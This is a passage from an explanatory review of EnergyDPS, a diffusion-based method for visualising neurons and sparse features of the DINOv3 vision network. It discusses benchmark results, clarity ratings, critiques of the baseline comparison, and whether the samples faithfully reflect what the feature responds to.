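Here x′ᵢ₋₁ is the image after an ordinary diffusion step, x̂₀ is the estimated clean image, ζᵢ is the step size, and ∇s(x̂₀) is the gradient of the activation with respect to the noisy image. The diffusion model needs no further training, so the same model works for thousands of features.

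The samples follow q only approximately, because EnergyDPS uses a single estimate of the clean image. An exact method would have to consider every clean image that the noisy one could still become. Early in the process, a noisy image may still turn into either facet, and the estimate may be a blur of both. The nudge may then favour one facet more than the formula does.

Two practical choices also affect the proportions. First, EnergyDPS switches off the pull whenever the activation passes a preset cap. In the example, a cap at 6 would remove most of B's advantage over A. Second, the activation it raises is 0.3 times the highest value on the feature's 16-by-16 grid plus 0.7 times the average over the whole grid, with negative values counted as zero. A feature that fires at 10 in one position and nowhere else scores about 3.03, while one that fires at 4 everywhere scores 4. This favours patterns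 that fill the picture, such as a tennis court, over small objects, such as a ball.

### Results for sparse features

Zhou and colleagues studied a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. They trained a transcoder on a million ImageNet pictures, with 64 features active at each position, until it accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations it was trained to reproduce.

The researchers then visualised 100 randomly chosen features with each of three methods, tuned to activate the features about as strongly as the top four ImageNet photographs did. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The clarity scores come from four people and two AI models, who rated from 1 to 4 how clearly a set of four images showed a shared concept, without being told which method had produced the images.

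| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity: people | Clarity: GPT-5.4 | Clarity: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters found EnergyDPS's images the clearest. The table averages the scores of all four people, while the paper's summary gives 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, the averages for the first three people. EnergyDPS's lead over MACO varied widely, from 2.90 against 2.77 for one person to 3.57 against 1.02 for another.

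The quality measures are weaker evidence, because a diffusion model trained on photographs should produce good-looking images whether or not they explain the feature. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had almost the same QualiCLIP score, though EnergyDPS still did much better on NRQM.

The comparison with MACO is also flawed, because the baseline may differ from Fel and colleagues' phase-based method. The appendix describes the baseline as optimising pixels directly and expands the acronym differently, as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization".

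DiffExplainer's images activated the features nearly as strongly as EnergyDPS's did, so they scored almost as well on the paper's own measure of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues object that DiffExplainer's images often show different subjects from the top photographs and from the other methods' images. This is a reason for caution, but the top photographs may cover only one facet of a feature.

EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching all of ImageNet for a feature's top photographs took about 71 minutes, although a single search could record the activations of many features.

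For one feature, samples at low activations showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, often with no clear ball, while samples at high activations consistently showed a tennis ball in more varied surroundings. This resembles the example with facets A and B, and suggests that the main comparison, which used the activation level of the top photographs, may have missed weaker facets. But this is only one illustrative case, and courts and balls usually appear together. Testing the feature on photographs of empty courts, and of tennis balls elsewhere, would show whether each activates it on its own.

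GPT-5.4 also rated EnergyDPS images as clearer for sparse features than for single neurons, with average scores of 2.90 and 2.24 across 100 of each. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found that the benefit of sparse features depends on the network. They made MACO images for the six units that contributed most to a prediction and checked whether the network gave the image the same class. In a vision transformer, it did so 11% of the time with neurons and 99% with sparse features. In a ResNet-50 trained with an earlier version of DINO, it did so 79% of the time with neurons and 48% with sparse features. That network is also convolutional and learned without labels, so the advantage of sparse features in DINOv3 may depend on the measure used.

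### Content the feature never asked for

Fel and colleagues think the contribution of a learned image model cannot be separated from that of the network under study. Görgün and colleagues see promise in diffusion models but warn that their artefacts could make images less faithful.

Zhou and colleagues reply that people can inspect natural images directly, and that DINOv3 learned to represent such images. Their principle also allows samples to depart from natural images only as far as the target activation requires. They accept that realism is not the same as interpretability, and that their method may miss unnatural patterns that the network uses.

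This reply deals with only part of the objection. Suppose a feature responds only to birds, and 80% of natural bird pictures include a branch. Pictures with and without a branch activate the feature equally, so q preserves their proportions and 80% of the sampled bird pictures will include one. The feature does not respond to these branches, even though the diffusion model did not invent them. Sampling therefore loses one of the main advantages of optimised images over photographs. The researcher can partly recover it by comparing the activations of sampled birds with and without branches.

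In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a text prompt, guiding the samples towards both the feature and a caption about a great white shark. As they strengthened the caption's guidance, the subject of the images changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They present this as a warning against prompts. It also means that a high activation does not prove that the feature is responsible for an image's main subject. A diffusion model could also influence the subject, less visibly than a prompt does.

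They also replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM hardly changed. They conclude that any explanation depends on the chosen image model. But these scores measure image quality, not whether the two models generated the same concepts. The formula sets a definite limit, because an image with zero probability under p also has zero probability under q. If the model can generate only faces, no value of β will reveal that a feature responds to shopfronts. A facet that appears with several image models is therefore better supported than one that appears with a single model.

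Zhou and colleagues don't report a test on neurons or features whose facets are already known. Their clarity scores can't replace such a test, because the raters looked for a single concept shared by all four images. Two shopfronts and two rows of shelves would probably score lower than four shopfronts, even if the feature responds to both shopfronts and shelves. They also take varied samples from a single neuron as a sign of superposition, although a neuron with several facets would produce varied samples too.

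ImageNet's grocery store neuron would be a good test case. Researchers could use labelled photographs to estimate how common each facet is and how strongly it activates the neuron, then calculate the expected proportions for several values of β. They could then count the facets in a few hundred samples to check whether the sampler follows the formula. If shopfronts were missing where the formula predicts many, the likely cause would be the sampler or the image model, because the photographs would have shown that the neuron responds to shopfronts.
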